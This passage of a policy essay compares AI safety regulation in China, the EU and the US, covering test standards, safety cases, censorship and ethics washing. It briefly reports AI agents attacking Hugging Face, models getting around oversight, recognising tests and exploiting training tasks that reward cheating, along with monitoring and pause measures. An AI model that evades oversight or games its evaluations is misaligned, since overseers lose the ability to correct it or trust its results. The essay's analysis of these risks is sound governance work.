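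The provider also writes its own test questions. The standard suggests training the model on a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. It doesn't require the final test to use different questions, so a high score may partly reflect training on the same ones. The tests consist of questions and answers, so they would not have shown how OpenAI's agents would behave over many hours on an impossible task.

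Some of the other rules deal with problems that appear after release. Providers should update their question banks monthly and their keyword lists weekly. They must reassess the model after an important update, and the standard lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to correct faults found in use. These rules are appropriate because a small amount of retraining can undo earlier safeguards.

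CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter rules, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The consent requirement is also a good reason for doubt, since a collection of ordinary web pages contains personal details about a vast number of people, and no developer could ask them all. Either the assessors accept another legal ground for most of the web, or they overlook many breaches.

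The standard offers little help to someone like Anna after a leak. It requires providers to have a channel for complaints and a time limit for handling them, but it sets no compensation, so she would have to rely on China's general civil law.

### From a framework to new standards

China's next standards will probably cover more than offensive or forbidden text. In September 2025, the committee responsible for GB/T 45654 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures and that China tends to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Ten days after the release, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

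According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version of the framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. It grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, reports that an addendum on trustworthy AI requires ultimate human control and value alignment.

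One of the framework's countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, which O'Brien and colleagues tested for biology. Another is a circuit breaker for extreme situations. For open-weight models, the framework proposes little more than better assessment of how faults spread from one model to those built on it. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and better assessment would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

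### The European Union's duties for large models

The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties and few numerical requirements. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The open-source exemption covers only some of these duties.

The EU AI Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

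The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, checking inputs and outputs, and releasing the model in stages. The developer chooses which measures to combine and explains to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable.

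Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On paper, this is a much stronger outside check than a score on questions the provider wrote.

The weakness of these requirements is that a developer may not know in advance how much they must do to comply. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, argues that the AI Act and similar instruments often lack controls that engineers can enforce throughout development. Catapang proposes a set of gates at each stage. A model that misses a numerical threshold, for example on unequal error rates, can't move on until someone has dealt with the problem, and the system keeps a record for auditors. The gates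 also cover legal duties and training's carbon emissions and water use.

Catapang has published criteria for testing the scheme but has not yet tested it. A gate's usefulness depends on its threshold, as China's 90 per cent threshold shows. Still, if the developer set and published a threshold before training, the Commission would have something definite to check, and a stricter threshold could follow next year.

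OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, shows how a developer puts such laws into practice. It covers both the Californian and European laws on advanced models. Its risk procedures apply to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. The attack on Hugging Face came less than two months later, mostly from agents running on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Rules that focus on release can take effect too late if a model is dangerous during testing.

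These parts of the AI Act would not compensate Anna if a model revealed her diagnosis. The GDPR, which lets people claim for distress as well as financial loss, would probably help her more.

### Banning what a system can produce

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a more specific rule, which bans systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced both in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

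A provider can't sell an image generator in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards against nudification, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The ban could therefore apply to a general image model without such safeguards, as well as to an app that advertises undressing people.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps and images off their services.

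No threshold has yet been set for what counts as "adequate", and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Suppose a service receives 10 million image requests a month, of which 10,000 ask for a forbidden picture. A filter that stops 99 per cent of these would still let through 100 pictures, each of which can do serious harm. A regulator could reasonably ask for more than one layer of protection, because mistakenly refusing a lawful request usually does far less damage than producing a forbidden picture.

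Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the law professor Philipp Hacker, who expects the ban to make this content harder to produce and to make large companies think more about safeguards. This modest claim is probably correct. The ban will do less to stop sites outside the EU or people who remove the safeguards from open-weight models at home.

On the same date, a grace period ended for older generative systems. Their providers must now add a machine-readable mark showing that the output is AI-generated, and Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Compliance with this duty is easier to check, because anyone with a suitable detector can tell whether a picture carries the mark. The mark may help a platform find the picture, but it doesn't protect the woman shown in it.

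### Purchasing rules, state laws and promises in the United States

American requirements come mostly from federal purchasing, from states and cities, and from promises by companies.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour. A vendor can show that it complies by disclosing its instructions to the model, its specification or its test results. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing the model.

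Any buyer may specify what it wants, and such disclosure is also useful to the public. But the order has no agreed test of neutrality, so officials can punish answers they dislike. Although the rule formally covers only what the government buys, a company might prefer to give everyone the version that pleases the government, because training a separate model for one customer is expensive.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine. However, the act doesn't require developers to hire outside auditors, and it lets them decide most of what their frameworks promise.

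New York City bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer publishes a summary. Selection rates are simple enough for outsiders to understand, but they don't measure whether the tool picks good candidates.

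In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

Some companies say they want binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. Until Congress passes them, OpenAI plans to keep supporting state laws. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company also wants international standards that define what counts as good evidence and how rigorous technical safeguards must be. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for advanced AI by early 2027.

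The developers know the most about how their safeguards fail, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. But they would also benefit from a standard that they already meet and that a smaller rival would find expensive. A body of this kind would be more credible if people from outside the industry could vote on its standards and see the test results.

### Safety cases

A pass mark suits risks that people already know how to measure. For newer risks, OpenAI has proposed borrowing the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

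For the clinic's assistant, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to book appointments. One supporting claim would be that it can open only the files of the person asking, with a test of the access rules as evidence. Another would be that it declines questions about other patients, which the supplier could support with paired requests from nurses and former husbands. A third would be that staff can stop it within a minute. The supplier must also explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim, and a reviewer looks for gaps, such as the possibility that the model recognised it was being tested.

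The format makes assumptions visible, but a long argument can look stronger than it is. If the main claim depends on five supporting claims, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent. A case is stronger when one safeguard can make up for the failure of another, so that a failure of the access rules does no harm if the model still declines the request.

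OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI treats that as a distant goal because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first guidelines. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise tests, with a threshold that blocks further work. They should attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Serious monitoring alerts should pause a run automatically. These guidelines appear to respond to the Hugging Face incident.

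The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. OpenAI's advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

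These people can stop a model, and OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold one back. But in aviation a regulator can reject a company's safety case, whereas OpenAI both writes and judges its own. thezvi thinks the September proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, though perhaps not enough. A law could turn the proposal into governance with a fairly small change, by requiring the developer to send the safety case to an independent reviewer and wait for an answer before continuing training.

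### The same tools in a censor's hands

A classifier learns to flag whatever its labels mark as bad. Similarly, the same mathematics can train a reward model to give higher scores to discretion about a neighbour's illness or to silence about a massacre. The most serious objection to making such tools compulsory is that the government that requires them may also decide what they suppress.

Under GB/T 45654, a leaked diagnosis and a sentence that harms the national image each count as one bad answer in the same test. But the standard gives more attention to political content. The provider's keyword list should contain at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks to "socialist core values" and at least 100 for each type of discrimination, but there is no minimum for privacy. This fits Sheehan and Singer's judgement that China's binding AI rules have been motivated mainly by control of politically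 sensitive content, and less by privacy and discrimination.

Xia mentions a related worry, that a single ethics for machines could increase the power of whoever operates them. Training can also hide censorship better than blocking a website does, because readers who see an error page know that something is missing, while readers who get a fluent but incomplete answer may not.

Defenders can reply that China's internet companies were filtering political content long before chatbots existed, so if Europe did without privacy filters, it would leave Anna exposed without making any Chinese dissident freer. This is convincing for keyword lists, which are old and simple. It is less so for newer methods, because better classifiers make fewer of the mistakes that often alert users to a censor.

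Wang's defence is different: keep the compulsory part small. People who can't agree on the best values may still agree on which outcomes to avoid, so the law should rule out only clear dangers. But Wang's benchmark is "mainstream values", which the Interim Measures and two related sets of rules already require providers to uphold. Wang concedes that a minimum defined this way can hide the interests of other groups. When the government decides what is mainstream, it can expand the minimum to include whatever it wants.

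A more useful way to limit such rules is to ask whom they protect. The European ban on sexual deepfakes protects an identifiable person, who can consent to the picture or take the maker to court. When a rule protects the national image, there is no such person to give consent, so officials decide what counts as harm. Rules that protect identifiable people are harder to apply too broadly, but politicians can abuse them too. A candidate for president might use a privacy rule to stop a chatbot from discussing an illness that voters have good reason to know about. Independent courts have to settle such cases because better filters can't.

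### Ethics washing

Companies can also misuse these tools to look more responsible than they are, a practice called ethics washing. A study by Yang Jin and Du Yanyong, in the same journal issue as Xia's article, separates two forms of it, insincere motives and false results. The distinction is useful because a regulator seldom needs to know a company's motives. A supplier may sincerely claim on its website that its assistant protects patients' privacy, but the claim is still false if the assistant reveals one diagnosis in every 20 attempts.

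Wang argues that law is better than ethics at establishing such facts and can compel a company to act on them. A company under a legal duty may have to disclose its bad results as well as its good ones. This helps against vague promises, but less so when the legal test is poor. A model could fail every question on privacy and still pass such a test, and the company could then advertise that it "meets the national standard", which is more persuasive than any statement of principles.

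A standard can also take away a legal remedy from people who are harmed. Wang proposes that a developer of self-driving cars who meets national safety standards should not be liable for negligence after an accident, although it would have to recall cars if it discovered a defect. The rule would give developers a clear reason to comply and would spare them from paying for accidents they could not have prevented.

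If it applied to chatbots, it could leave Anna without a remedy, because the model that revealed her illness had scored 93 per cent. A court could instead treat a pass as evidence that the developer took care, and let Anna show that the test barely covered the harm she suffered. Regulators could reduce such disputes by choosing the test questions, setting a separate pass mark for each kind of harm, and publishing failures as well as passes.
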